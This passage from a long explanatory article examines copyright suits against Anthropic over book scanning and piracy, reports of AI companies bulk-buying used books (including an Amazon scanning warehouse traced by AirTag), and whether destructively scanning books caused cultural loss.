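The settlement also includes a version of Anthropic's denial that it trained commercial models on pirated books, but this version covers only LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, not Books3.

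### Why no appeals court reviewed the scanning

Anthropic was the first to try to appeal. According to the *Joint Case Management Statement*, it asked Alsup to let it appeal the fair-use order immediately or else to reconsider the order, arguing among other things that there was no "central library". It also asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification. Both sides had finished their written arguments on that request when they settled, and neither court ruled.

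The authors would normally have had to wait for a final judgment before appealing the rulings on scanning and training, and the settlement ended the case before that point. Both sides avoided a serious risk, because a Ninth Circuit decision would have bound federal trial judges across the western states. An appeal could have made one judge's approval of scanning the rule there, or overturned the ruling that protected Anthropic's most expensive collection of books.

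Alsup also decided the scanning question before he certified a class, so his ruling ordinarily doesn't stop authors and publishers who weren't yet suing from raising it again.

### Cognella's challenge to the scanning

Cognella, a California company that publishes textbooks and course readers, sued Anthropic on 4 May 2026. Cognella (2026) alleges that Anthropic has bought books since 2024, often in batches of tens of thousands, and scanned them for AI training without the copyright owners' permission. It also accuses Anthropic of downloading Cognella's books from pirate collections, sharing pirated files with other users, removing copyright notices and storing near-verbatim copies inside Claude. Anthropic has disputed similar accusations in other cases, and no court has ruled on Cognella's claims.

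The complaint has a section on "Unauthorized Scanning," but its first legal claim, for direct infringement, does not list scanning among the infringing acts. That claim refers to "pirated copies" of Cognella's works, and the acts it lists include torrenting, copying during data preparation and copying during training. Cognella can argue that the claim also covers scanning because it incorporates the earlier allegations, but a judge may expect a clearer statement before ruling on whether the scans were lawful.

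Cognella would also need evidence that Anthropic scanned its books. It cites public catalogues of the pirate collections to show that Anthropic pirated its books, but it offers nothing comparable for the scans. The allegation is plausible because Anthropic's buyers were interested in textbooks, and discovery could settle it. The complaint takes many of its facts from Alsup's order but doesn't mention that he found the scanning to be fair use. Cognella will have to explain why he was wrong, and the Second Circuit's decision against the Internet Archive would probably be its best source of arguments.

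The settlement could limit the case too. Cognella says it wants to control its own lawsuit, but it doesn't say in the complaint whether it opted its books out of the settlement. If any of them are on the Works List and nobody opted them out, the release should bar Cognella's past claims over those titles, including claims over scanning.

Law360's *Cognella, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) lists the case before Judge Rita Lin in the Northern District of California. As of early December 2026, no answer from Anthropic and no ruling on the scanning had been reported.

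### Other suits that involve scanned books

Eleven days after Cognella sued, the same lawyers filed *Kwon v. Anthropic* (2026) for 32 writers, including the novelists R. O. Kwon and Chang-rae Lee, and two authors' companies. Their complaint repeats the allegation about scanning almost word for word, but they do say they opted out of the settlement. The release therefore shouldn't bar their claims, though they face the same difficulty proving that Anthropic scanned their particular books.

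Daniel Gilbert's suit in Massachusetts avoids that difficulty in part, because Anthropic has acknowledged buying a print copy of his book. In its answer, Anthropic (2026) denied every allegation it didn't specifically admit and counterclaimed for a declaration that it had not infringed. If the court considers the purchased copy, it could issue a second ruling on scanning, which a different appeals court would review. The counterclaim may also keep the question before the court if Gilbert drops his claims.

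Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music sued Anthropic, Amodei and Mann on 28 August 2026. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic’s Claude Is Facing the Music Publishers Now* (2026), they allege that the company took lyrics and sheet music from scanned books, pirate collections and websites, and that Claude gives users copied lyrics. Alsup's reasoning would protect scanning a purchased songbook as much as scanning a purchased novel. The claim about copied lyrics is more dangerous for Anthropic, because Alsup stressed that the authors in his case had no evidence that Claude gave users copies of their work.

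Two other music cases seem to concern only piracy. PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026) describes a January complaint over books of lyrics and sheet music from LibGen and the mirror. PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music sues Anthropic* (2026) describes a similar August complaint over LibGen.

Encyclopaedia Britannica filed the newest case in Delaware on 4 December. Entangled Text's *Encyclopaedia Britannica sues Anthropic, saying Claude repeats its articles* (2026) reports that the complaint covers training, Claude's use of live web pages and near-verbatim answers. Britannica wants the court to order the destruction of Claude models built with its articles, a far harsher remedy than anything in the settlement. The report doesn't mention scanned books. Any appeal would go to the Third Circuit, which ruled against ROSS in September.

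### Opting out and the time limit

Rightsholders submitted only 350 valid opt-outs on time, covering 1,802 works, but some of these rightsholders could win much more by suing. Carlson LLC, which owns the *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* series, sued Anthropic and Meta on 19 November. It wants up to $150,000 for each of 26 books, or $3.9 million in total. It would have received roughly $78,000 from the settlement, and could now end up with nothing.

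Anthropic has fought the opt-out suits partly on procedural grounds. In December 2025, John Carreyrou and five other authors sued Anthropic and seven other technology companies. The publisher of *Chicken Soup for the Soul* filed a nearly identical case in March. In a court notice that month, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted the claims against it separated from each case and linked to the original lawsuit. Judge Casey Pitts agreed in June to split up the authors' suit (Levy, 2026, *Anthropic, Nvidia Sway Judge to Split Authors’ AI Copyright Suit*, Bloomberg Law).

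Anthropic also says some of these authors sued too late. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic moves to dismiss John Carreyrou's lawsuit* (2026) explains that copyright plaintiffs have three years to sue, and that Anthropic had disclosed its use of Books3 in a paper published on 9 December 2021, four years before Carreyrou's suit. Anthropic used the time limit again to oppose the authors' amended claims, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*.

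That defence is much weaker against claims over scanning. Anthropic began buying print books in bulk in 2024, so even if the three years run from the day of the scan, the earliest claims won't expire until 2027. If the three years run instead from when an author could reasonably have learned of the project, Alsup's order of June 2025 is a likely starting point, and authors might have until June 2028 to sue.

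## Who else buys books in bulk for AI

Anthropic says that AI companies commonly buy books for training, according to The Next Web's *Booksellers fear their rarest books are being pulped to feed AI*. Anthropic has an interest in not looking unusual, but independent evidence supports the claim. In January 2026, about two weeks before the Washington Post's report on Project Panama, the wholesaler Ingram wrote to publishers about a "growing trend" of AI companies buying printed books to scan (Publishers Weekly, *Ingram Offers to Not Sell Books to AI Companies*, 2026). Ingram is a credible source because wholesalers generally know their customers. Its offer not to sell books to AI companies can't prevent a book from being scanned, though, since a company it turns down can buy the same title in a shop.

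Bulk buyers are harder to identify in the second-hand trade. Online marketplaces such as Biblio and Alibris hide the buyer's identity, and a bulk order may go first to a distribution centre where staff check the books, so the seller never sees the final address. In July 2026, the technology news site 404 Media got around this by asking a bookseller to hide a tracking device in a shipment.

### The Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas

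The bookseller had received an order for about 1,000 books through Biblio and suspected that an AI company was behind it. Emanuel Maiberg, a co-founder of 404 Media, supplied an Apple AirTag tracker, which the seller slipped into one of the books. 404 Media published the result on 17 August in *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*.

GeekWire retraced the route. The book flew from California to Milwaukee and spent two weeks in a distribution warehouse near Kenosha, Wisconsin. A truck then took it to LAS8, an Amazon building in Las Vegas, stopping overnight in Grand Junction, Colorado. The destination puzzled Maiberg at first because LAS8 mostly prints books to order. But the AirTag was at the north end of the building, where Amazon workers on an online forum described a separate operation called VGT3, whose logo is a tyrannosaurus holding an open book.

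A week later, an anonymous employee described the work in 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*. The employee unpacked books into plastic bins and had heard that workers at the next station scan the barcodes to weed out duplicates and books Amazon doesn't need. An operator then slides each remaining book into a cutting machine and presses a button to bring down the blade. The loose pages travel on carts, apparently with cardboard between books, to fast sheet-fed scanners. Afterwards, workers throw the paper into large open boxes, where pages from different books mix.

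Many of the books were new, and some were still sealed. Others looked like library discards, including shipments from London with many from the University of London. The employee also saw German and Russian books, whole pallets of Japanese ones, and papers presented to the British Parliament. Staff said that rejected books went back to the vendors, but the employee doubted this after seeing them thrown into containers six or seven feet tall next to the cutting machines. If the employee is right, Amazon also destroys some books without scanning them.

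The employee counted roughly 20 to 25 scanners. Assuming each averaged 200 images a minute for eight hours a day, they could scan 6,400 to 8,000 books of 300 pages a day, or 1.6 to 2 million in a year of 250 working days. The actual output may be much lower, because workers on the forum said that the site ran short of books earlier in 2026 and at one point had none left, according to The Next Web's *An AirTag in a rare book led to an Amazon book scanning warehouse*.

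Amazon said in a one-sentence statement to reporters that it buys books on the open market to improve its "products and services". It did not mention AI or deny the report.

The evidence that Amazon cuts up and scans books at VGT3 is strong, because the forum posts and the interview agree and the tracker led to the same building. The tracker can't show that anyone cut up that book, but the workers' accounts make it likely. The purpose of the scanning is less certain. Staff first heard that the scans were for Kindle e-books, but the employee didn't believe this because of copyright. Amazon has also digitised books for two decades for its Search Inside the Book feature, but GeekWire points out that publishers supply those files.

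Amazon might also be scanning old books to reprint them, given the printing business in the same building. But it would need permission to reprint anything still in copyright, which includes most books published since 1970. AI training fits the facts better than any of these explanations, and Amazon develops its own language models. Still, Amazon hasn't confirmed that purpose, though 404 Media's headlines state it as fact.

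### How a buyer works through a list of ISBNs

Another bookseller, who specialises in foreign-language books, told 404 Media that he used to sell about 20 in a good week but had regularly sold hundreds a week since April 2026 (*AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*, 21 July 2026). Bulk buyers usually want books on a particular subject, 404 Media explained, but the books in these orders had little in common except that they all had ISBNs. The orders included none of the rare books without ISBNs that he also sells.

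No buyer has published its method, but software could easily produce this pattern without anyone needing to know what the books are about. The buyer would start with a catalogue of ISBNs, since most of the possible numbers don't belong to any book. The software would remove the editions the company already has, look up each remaining number on the marketplaces, and order a copy if the price is below a set limit. When the book arrived, a worker would scan the barcode and the software would cross the number off.

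A buyer like this would place orders that look random to a bookseller. One Australian shop received an order for a 1970s soil mechanics manual and a $9 poetry book that had sat unsold for 20 years. The buyer could also order at any hour and with little concern about price, as many booksellers have reported.

Some booksellers infer that AI companies are trying to scan every book with an ISBN. In a passage quoted by FlowingData, Maiberg wrote that the barcode scanning at VGT3 "gives further credence" to this theory. That is weak evidence by itself, because any large book warehouse scans barcodes. The removal of duplicates is better evidence, because a reseller would want several copies of a popular title, while a company that wants the text needs only one.

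A buyer who wants only one copy of each book may still not want every book. A single shop would be unable to tell a buyer with a list of two million chosen ISBNs from one with a complete list. The Amazon employee said workers set aside books the company didn't need as well as duplicates, which may mean Amazon's list is selective.

A list of ISBNs also leaves out many books, including most from before 1970, many pamphlets and privately printed books, and books published before their countries joined the system. An old text can still be on the list if it has a modern reprint. One American seller's mystery orders included a collection of General Israel Putnam's military orders from 1777, and a recent enough reprint would have an ISBN.

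Markus Brandis, who chairs an association of German antiquarian booksellers, said its members weren't the bulk buyers' main target because they deal mostly in old and valuable books, according to Nasha Niva's *Books are being mass-purchased from used bookstores across Germany*. The buyers mainly wanted scholarly and specialist books from the second half of the twentieth century.

Amazon probably has other sources. The library discards at VGT3 arrived in jumbled containers, which suggests that someone bought them by the load rather than by ISBN. Those loads could include books without ISBNs, though the employee didn't describe what happens to such books.

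### ISBNdb's withdrawn offer

A company that wants to buy this way needs a good catalogue, which may be why the database company ISBNdb advertised to AI developers that it could supply between 1,000 and a million printed books. It promised a confidentiality agreement, a "strict NDA on every engagement", and said it would never disclose a buyer's name, according to The Next Web's *AI firms are buying up old books*. ISBNdb also acknowledged that "the optics problem is real" and suggested that clients describe the scanning as digital preservation.

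ISBNdb told clients that buying second-hand books deprives no author of income. But an author might have earned money if the client had needed to buy an e-book or a licence instead.

On 30 July, nine days after the first report on these pages, ISBNdb denied ever having bought or scanned a book, according to 404 Media. No public evidence contradicts this. Piper's *What's Actually Being Lost When AI Destroys Books* reports that The Atlantic's Alex Reisner spoke to booksellers and found none with a record of an order from ISBNdb. This is only modest support for the denial, because ISBNdb had promised secrecy and the marketplaces hide buyers' names. Many people wrongly took the advertisement as evidence of a purchase. Maiberg complained in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that a viral post had misrepresented his article and confused people about what was happening.

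### 2077AI's list of 3,001 books

The request that 2077AI, an AI lab based in Singapore, sent to Dutch antiquarian dealers is better documented, because Pieter de Vries, a dealer in Haarlem, kept the email. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam or phishing’* (Sataua, 2026), an article for Fortune, describes the attached spreadsheet of 3,001 titles. The sender, who gave her name as Natalia, asked de Vries to find matching copies, quote prices and estimate the cost of shipping them to China. He took the message for spam and ignored it. He said that several colleagues had received the same request and ignored it too.

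Most of the books on the list came out in 2020 and 2021, from academic publishers such as Elsevier, Wiley and Routledge. De Vries deals in old and rare books, so the sender probably hadn't paid much attention to his stock. The books are just old enough to avoid text written with ChatGPT. But academic publishers sell most of their recent books in digital form, so this buyer can't have been looking mainly for texts that exist only on paper.

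The email didn't mention AI. Its explanation, quoted in the Washington Monthly, was a project "that focuses on collecting books in multiple languages, currently mainly in English". Training is the most likely reason for an AI lab to want such a collection. But 2077AI didn't answer Fortune's questions, and no report shows that it bought any of the books.

### Zoom Books

Zoom Books, a Canadian company that calls itself a book recycler, appears in many more booksellers' accounts. One of the first accounts came from Michael Ströter in Bielefeld, Germany, who sells second-hand books as a hobby and usually sold no more than three a day. According to Praxis Psychologie Berlin's *AI training using second-hand books*, he received an order from Zoom Books at 2.53 am on 30 April 2026, and more followed.

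In Berlin, the Hennwack bookshop received unusual orders for several days. A Canadian company then offered to buy half its stock, and later all of it, but the shop refused. Brandis knew of German dealers who had made €10,000, €20,000 or €50,000 from bulk sales in a few weeks. The Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that Zoom Books had bought pallets of out-of-print cookbooks, biographies and fiction. Verfassungsblog (2026), a German site about constitutional law, estimated that Zoom Books had bought hundreds of thousands of non-fiction titles in Europe. The shipments pass through temporary warehouses in Germany to Canada and the United States, according to the Serbian magazine Vreme.

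American sellers had noticed similar orders. Steiner (2026), in *Is Amazon Facilitating AI Destruction of Books?*, quoted one who made more than half of their sales to two buyers, Zoom Books and CollegeBooksDirect. Another described an order for about 62 books, most of them in foreign languages. Sellers on Amazon can't easily refuse such orders, because Amazon threatens to deactivate accounts with cancellation rates above 2.5%. One seller's rate rose from zero to 8.55% after they cancelled a single Zoom Books order.

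Booksellers suspect AI partly because they can't see how anyone could resell the books at a profit. A Wellington bookseller told 1News that postage and tariffs could turn a $10 book into a $40 one (*Wellington second-hand bookstore's mysterious orders*, 2026). A reseller would then have to charge more than four times the shop's price.

One seller suggested that Zoom Books might be trying to control the supply of obscure titles, rather than buying for AI. If it owned the only three copies of a title on the market, it could set the price. A reseller could also use ISBN lists, so the odd mixture of titles doesn't rule this out. But nobody had bought one of the poetry books in 20 years, so reselling it would be a slow way to make money.

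Zoom Books has denied the accusations several times. In May, after a Spanish report said its purchases were feeding AI models, it called the claims "categorically false" (Somers, 2026, *Zoom Books Responds To Accusations of Selling Books For AI Scraping*). It said that it doesn't digitise or destroy books for AI training "nor for any other purpose". It later said that it resells books intact and recycles those it can't place, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement because recycling destroys books. It told SRF that the purchases were part of its normal trade.

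The company wouldn't say whether it sells intact books to AI companies that then scan them, citing confidentiality agreements with its customers. Either an ordinary reseller or a middleman supplying a scanning operation could truthfully say that it neither scanned nor cut up anything. The accounts show that Zoom Books bought on a large scale in several countries, but nobody has publicly traced any of its purchases to a scanner.

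### Which purchases lead back to Anthropic

The court papers document Anthropic's own bulk buying, but none of the purchases described in this section is publicly linked to the company. The tracked book went to Amazon, and 2077AI wanted its books sent to China. ISBNdb mentioned Anthropic repeatedly on the pages it withdrew, but says it has never worked with Anthropic or any other AI lab.

Anthropic says it has never bought from Zoom Books. That doesn't rule out buying from another dealer that had bought from Zoom Books, but there is no evidence that Anthropic did so. The anonymous orders on Biblio and Alibris could have come from Anthropic, Amazon, or a company nobody has named yet. Elon Musk's xAI has said publicly that it doesn't buy and destroy rare books, which doesn't rule out buying common ones.

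Booksellers are still reporting new cases. On 3 September, Hyland (2026) wrote in *Destructive scanning and the ‘fair use’ doctrine* that two Irish sellers, MW Books in Claregalway and Kennys of Galway, had received mysterious bulk orders from abroad. The books' subjects ranged from marriage litigation in medieval England to the history of Connemara.

A government inquiry could probably identify more of the buyers. The Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, can demand sales records that marketplaces and middlemen won't show to booksellers or reporters. In August, civil society groups asked the agency to investigate AI companies that buy and destroy books, according to Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026).

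## Whether destroying the books was a cultural loss

The advocacy groups that complained to the Federal Trade Commission about unfair competition in August 2026 also warned that AI companies might be destroying rare books, including the last copies of some, according to the OECD's *AI Companies Accused of Destroying Books for Model Training, Prompting FTC Scrutiny* (2026), another of its AI-generated incident entries. Anthropic's victory in court doesn't answer that charge, although Bruggeman thinks the lawsuit settled the critics' point. The court decided only what copyright law allowed, and a company can destroy the only copy of a book without infringing anyone's copyright.

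### How the outcry spread

In January, mostly technology sites and the book trade seem to have covered the story. Booksellers took it up in the spring, when they looked for an explanation for their strange bulk orders. Bookhaven, a small second-hand shop in New Zealand, found the Washington Post's article and complained in May of being "caught up in the machinations of AI giants", Steiner reported. On 9 June La Prensa, a newspaper in Panama, ran a story on the "secret operation" that shared the country's name. Later that month, NL Times' *Rare book dealers fear tech firms are destroying obscure editions* (2026) described similar suspicions among dealers across Europe.

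The wider public noticed the story in late July. Snopes traced the social media rumour to 404 Media's 21 July article about ISBNdb. That article probably did more to revive the story than the approval of the settlement the day before. SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026), an unsigned blog post, dates the next surge to a summary posted on X on 26 July. Elon Musk replied to it a day later, and dozens of outlets soon rewrote the story, many working from one another's articles. In an X post with 18 million views, one user mourned the "sum of human thought, digitized and shredded". Piper reports that the investor Michael Burry called the practice "evil incarnate".

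Musk wrote that he had asked the team at SpaceXAI, his AI company, to preserve any rare books in a library and "scan them the hard way". He didn't say how the team should decide which books were rare, and his instruction left the team free to cut up the rest.

By early August Euronews had published its article in about a dozen languages, including Arabic and Persian, and the Moroccan site Le360 had run its own version around then. Commentators disagreed about what was wrong. Carolan (2026) answered in the headline of an Irish Times column, *Why are AI firms bulk buying and pulping books?*, that it was cheaper than paying writers. Kupferschmid (2026) criticised AI developers on behalf of the Copyright Alliance in *AI Developers’ Trail of Book Destruction*. In Britain, The Spectator stated as fact that Anthropic had destroyed "texts of considerable rarity", though nobody had established this.

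### Rare, out of print and last known

An Anthropic spokesperson told Snopes that "None of our data acquisition programs buy and destroy 'rare' or 'antiquarian' books," and the company gave the same answer to the Guardian and the BBC. Judging how much this rules out requires separating some terms that much of the coverage mixed up.

A book goes out of print when its publisher stops selling new copies, so an old bestseller can be out of print while a hundred thousand copies survive. A book is rare when few copies survive or ever come up for sale, though dealers tend to reserve the word for books that collectors also want. A last known copy is the only one on record, though another may still turn up. According to the Washington Monthly, Alex Reisner wrote in The Atlantic that the destroyed books included technical and academic titles that were "rare" only in the sense of being out of print.

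When Snopes pressed Anthropic's spokesperson, the spokesperson distinguished valuable collectibles from books that are merely hard to find. That distinction makes sense for a collector, but a historian would draw the line elsewhere. A first edition of a famous novel may be worth thousands of dollars although every large library has the text, while a 1983 survey of one county's drainage may sell for $4 and survive in two copies. Anthropic's promise to spare collectibles protects the first edition but not the survey. A company that buys in bulk also needs a way to spot the books it has promised to spare, and the statement doesn't describe one.

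There is no confirmed case of an AI company destroying the last copy of a book. Kiowa County Press' *Destructive AI book scanning practices raise concern for rare books* noted that nobody had verified the stories about rare items. It also reported that a bookseller named Gloss had received several anonymous orders for obscure titles, but none for anything of antique value.

Derek Walker, of McNaughtan's bookshop in Edinburgh, judges loss by how many copies survive, which is a better measure than price. If a publisher printed 100 copies of an academic book and libraries hold 75 of them, the book is hard to buy, but destroying one copy does little harm. Walker has also sold the only surviving copy of an eighteenth-century edition, and cutting that up would be much more serious. The Chinese article *Anthropic“巴拿马计划”曝光！数百万旧书被切脊喂给ASI* (凤凰网, 2026; roughly, "Anthropic's 'Project Panama' exposed")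 includes his comparison and warns that AI companies order by ISBN and so can't distinguish a bestseller from the only surviving copy of a book.

If they do order by ISBN, though, Walker's eighteenth-century book was never in much danger, because books that old don't have ISBNs. Books published in small numbers since about 1970 are more at risk, including local histories, conference papers, technical manuals and poetry from tiny presses. Few of them would count as rare under Anthropic's definition.

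### What a library catalogue could show

Anyone with a list of the scanned titles could test the claim of loss. WorldCat, a catalogue run by the library cooperative OCLC, combines the records of thousands of libraries. A researcher would look up each ISBN there, find the other editions with the same text, and count the libraries that hold any of them. For a title with few holdings, the researcher would then check second-hand listings and public scans. They would also ask the national library of the country where the book was published, because many countries require publishers to deposit a copy of each new book there.

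Such a search could reduce two million titles to a list short enough for librarians to check by hand. It wouldn't be conclusive, because catalogues leave out private copies, and a title that no library holds may survive in a few hundred homes. Catalogues can also overstate what survives, since libraries lose books without always correcting the record, so a careful researcher would treat even two or three listed copies as a sign that a title may be at risk.

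The table applies the test to Walker's two examples and three others.

| Book that goes to the cutting machine | What survives elsewhere | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| A paperback of *The Da Vinci Code* | Millions of copies | One cheap reading copy |
| An academic book with 100 copies, 75 of them in libraries | Up to 99 copies | One copy that a scholar might have bought |
| A 1980s local history that no library holds | Perhaps a few copies in private homes | Possibly all access to the text |
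| A common novel with a notable reader's notes in the margins | Many copies of the novel, but not the notes | The notes |
| The only known copy of an eighteenth-century edition | Nothing, unless another copy turns up | The edition, and the physical evidence of how the printer made it |

Anthropic aimed to buy each title only once, which makes it less likely that any title was lost entirely. If six copies of an obscure book are for sale and Anthropic buys one, five remain. The risk grows if several companies work through similar lists, because six buyers could take all six copies without any of them ordering a duplicate. Even a very low rate of loss would add up. If one in every 100,000 books bought were a last copy (an invented rate), two million purchases would include 20 last copies.

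Nobody outside Anthropic can run the test, because the company hasn't published the titles. Goldin (2026) argues in *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This* that no record shows which books were destroyed, so nobody can prove the loss or trace it to anyone. That is true for the public, but Anthropic does have records. Alsup found that it made its own catalogue of the books and planned to keep the scans forever, so the company could check its purchases against WorldCat.

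Without the list, outsiders can't tell whether any scanned title no longer exists elsewhere, or which subjects and languages Anthropic bought most heavily. A library that would want to replace a lost book doesn't know to look for one. The lack of a list also hurts Anthropic if its statement is true, because it can't expect people to trust a claim they can't check.

### What a scan leaves out

In *The End of Books*, published in The Yale Review, Sheila Liming borrows the philosopher Jacques Derrida's distinction between the book, an object that someone can burn or throw in a dumpster, and the text, the chain of words, which lasts as long as people keep reading and interpreting it. Liming studied the novelist Edith Wharton's personal library and needed Wharton's own copies because the notes in them showed how Wharton had understood what she read.

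Historians also use marks in a copy to work out who owned it and where it travelled. SmarterArticles cites general guidance on digitisation from the rare-books section of IFLA, the international library federation. The guidance mentions bookplates, owners' signatures, library stamps and the codes that booksellers pencil inside a cover.

Scans preserve more of what is distinctive about individual copies than critics tend to acknowledge. Anthropic kept the page images, which show signatures and marginal notes unless the blade trimmed them off. The binding, the paper and anything tucked between the pages are gone, and probably the covers of hardbacks too. This hardly matters for most of the books, since the glued spine of a 1990s paperback is the same in every copy. But nobody can be sure in advance which copies will interest a historian, and workers processing thousands of books a day can't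 stop to look up the names written in them.

### Whether the books would have been thrown away anyway

Libraries discard books all the time, a practice they call weeding. Claire Sewell, an academic librarian whom Bruggeman quotes, explains that libraries have to remove old, damaged and rarely borrowed books to make room for ones that people want. In June 2018, Liming heard a construction loader pour thousands of volumes into a dumpster behind the university library near her office. The library was clearing its shelves to create lounge areas, according to the opening of her essay, which RealClearBooks' *The End of Books* (2026) reproduced.

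The second-hand trade also discards many books. Bruggeman, who resold books from the age of 16 until he was in graduate school, bought as many as 600 at a time from library sales and found that 60 to 70% of a load usually wasn't worth listing. One dealer quoted in Fine Books & Collections' *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI* sold books to bulk buyers after advertising 80% of them for 15 or 20 years, and expected most of them to end up in a dumpster or a donation box. Stuart Manley of Barter Books, in the north of England, said the world doesn't need five million copies of *The Da Vinci Code* and was glad to see unsaleable stock go.

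So only some of the destroyed books were wasted. If the dealer's 80% applied to two million books, the other 400,000 might have found readers, and donated books might have found readers too. The share that would have sold could be higher than 20%, because Anthropic also placed bulk orders with large distributors and wanted textbooks, which sell better than a dealer's oldest stock.

Bruggeman also mentions *Double Fold*, a 2001 book by the novelist Nicholson Baker about American libraries, as an earlier case of panic over the end of books. The title refers to a test for brittle paper, in which a librarian folds the corner of a page back and forth until it breaks. Librarians in San Francisco had told Baker that administrators sent a few hundred thousand books to a landfill after finding that the new library was too small for them.

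Much of *Double Fold* is about newspapers. Lossin describes in *Against the Universal Library* how the Library of Congress began to microfilm its historic newspapers in 1941. Staff sheared off the bindings with a machine they called a guillotine so the pages would lie flat for the camera. The library could no longer store the loose sheets, so it threw them out. Baker called this "destroying to preserve". Many of the filmed newspapers turned out to have pages missing.

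This is an awkward precedent for Anthropic's defenders, because Baker thought the libraries had done something terrible. He also showed that people may not notice the faults in a copy until the original is gone. If Anthropic's scan of a common paperback lacks a page, the company can buy another, but a page missing from the scan of the last surviving copy is lost for good. The libraries behaved worse in one respect, since they had a duty to look after the newspapers, while Anthropic had no such duty towards books it bought on the open market. However, the libraries let the public read the microfilm.

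### Who can read the scans

In *Why is Anthropic destroying millions of books?*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, Beierlein and Nguyen (2026) asked whether the contents of the books were lost forever. Anthropic still has the contents as scanned files. Goldin is concerned that when the only surviving copy is inside a system outsiders can't consult, readers have to trust whatever summary they get. Reisner argued more broadly that the process gives AI companies "tremendous power over what information people can access".

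Goldin's warning fully applies only to a text with no other surviving copies. Someone who doubts Claude's account of a well-known history book can borrow a copy and check.

Melanie Walsh, who teaches at the University of Washington's Information School, suggested that an obscure academic book might have more influence through Claude than it would have had on its own. She was speaking to Francesca Mancino, who wrote an essay on the subject for the New Yorker. Bruggeman quotes the remark and agrees, suggesting that a 2012 guide to Italian vineyards may do more good as training data than in a bookseller's basement in Idaho.

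That is plausible for a book nobody was reading, but it is hard to know how often it happens, since Anthropic didn't train on every book it scanned. Even when an obscure book improves an answer, its author usually doesn't gain a citation or a reader. Reisner also worried that this would keep experts from finding one another. A researcher who finds a forgotten monograph in a library can write to its author, but someone who reads an answer from Claude may never learn that the author exists.

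Anthropic couldn't open its collection to the public without risking a lawsuit like the one the Internet Archive lost. US copyright in a book written since 1978 normally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, and Anthropic isn't obliged to keep its files that long.

### Secrecy and symbolism

Anthropic's wish to keep the project quiet offended many people. Secrecy about bulk buying also makes scarce books harder to protect, because booksellers, who are the most likely to recognise them, can't hold them back from a scanning operation if they don't know who is buying. Nick Dawes, an Australian dealer with about 500,000 books, would happily sell books in bulk, but not irreplaceable ones, according to The Next Web. When a New York bookseller named DuPont tried to find out where her books were going, the marketplace Alibris told her that it didn't know their final destination, according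 to Hell Gate's *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores*.

Many sellers have mixed feelings. One told 404 Media that the orders brought in money and cleared old stock, but said they disliked the pulping of uncommon books (cited in Midlane, 2026, *AI Firms Are Buying up Old Books, Then Scanning and Destroying Them*).

Goldin considers the silence around Project Panama unprecedented, because people could recognise earlier destruction for what it was. San Francisco is a counterexample, since Baker heard about the landfill from librarians who wanted to tell someone. Buyers also don't normally tell a shop what will happen to a book. But few buyers have ever wanted millions of books, and a dealer has much less reason to question a stranger buying one paperback.

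The symbolic objection is the hardest to weigh against evidence. *AI Companies Are Pulping Our Humanity* (Simon, 2026), an essay in the art magazine Hyperallergic, begins with Michael Servetus, a theologian burnt at the stake in 1553. Only three copies of his *The Restoration of Christianity* survived, and Simon repeats the belief that John Calvin, who was responsible for the execution, saved one himself. Simon finds the AI companies more noxious than Calvin, who "at least had the excuse of his God".

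But people who burned heretical books wanted to stop others from reading them, whereas Anthropic wanted the words and had no use for the paper. A writer for the Norman Mailer Society (2026), who is unlikely to be hostile to literature, remembers using a department's paper cutter in 2010 to cut up a book for scanning, with much the same justification that Alsup later accepted.

Simon acknowledges that publishers routinely pulp unsold books, but he is horrified that companies are feeding human culture to a technology meant to replace the people who made it. The same objection would apply if Anthropic had scanned the books without cutting them up and then given them back. Because it concerns how AI companies treat writers, showing that other copies survive doesn't refute it, but it also gives no reason to think that any text has disappeared.

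### What AI companies could do differently

Care2's *AI Companies Are Buying Up Rare, Antique Books*, a petition with 27,869 signatures, asks OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic never to destroy a physical book again. That would protect both the last copy of a local history and every surplus copy of *The Da Vinci Code*. A student on the European Citizens' Initiative Forum made the more modest point that companies can process books without destroying them.

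According to Open's *Burn after Reading*, the Demand Progress Education Fund filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. The complaint might identify more of the buyers, but the agency has no obvious power to order a company to preserve a scarce book.

Musk's distinction between rare books and the rest is a more practical starting point, provided that someone checks library holdings before a book is cut. The software that removes duplicates could also look up each title in a library catalogue and set aside any that fewer than, say, five libraries hold. Leaving two million books intact might have cost an extra $25 million to $35 million, or $12.50 to $17.50 a book. If 1% of them were rare enough to set aside (an invented share), sparing those 20,000 would cost $250,000 to $350,000, a small part of what Anthropic spent on the project.

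Scanning them by hand wouldn't take long either. 凤凰网 reports that one of the Internet Archive's 70 scanning operators has scanned about 18,000 books in ten years. At that pace, all 70 would finish 20,000 books in about two months.

The company could then give the printed books to a library. This would carry some legal risk because the scan would no longer replace the original, but a publisher would have trouble proving lost sales of a book it stopped selling decades ago.

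Depositing the scans with libraries would help more readers, but it is legally harder. Without permission, a library couldn't let the public read books still in copyright. It might be able to keep the files in closed storage, let people search them as HathiTrust does, and make each book public when its copyright ends. But HathiTrust's scans came from books its member libraries already held, so a library that accepted Anthropic's files couldn't be sure of the same legal protection.

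Publishing the list of titles would be much cheaper, and librarians could run the test themselves. Anthropic has a strong reason to refuse, since the list would give authors the evidence they need to sue over scanning. Anthropic could instead show the list in confidence to a national library, which would report how many of the titles it couldn't find anywhere else.
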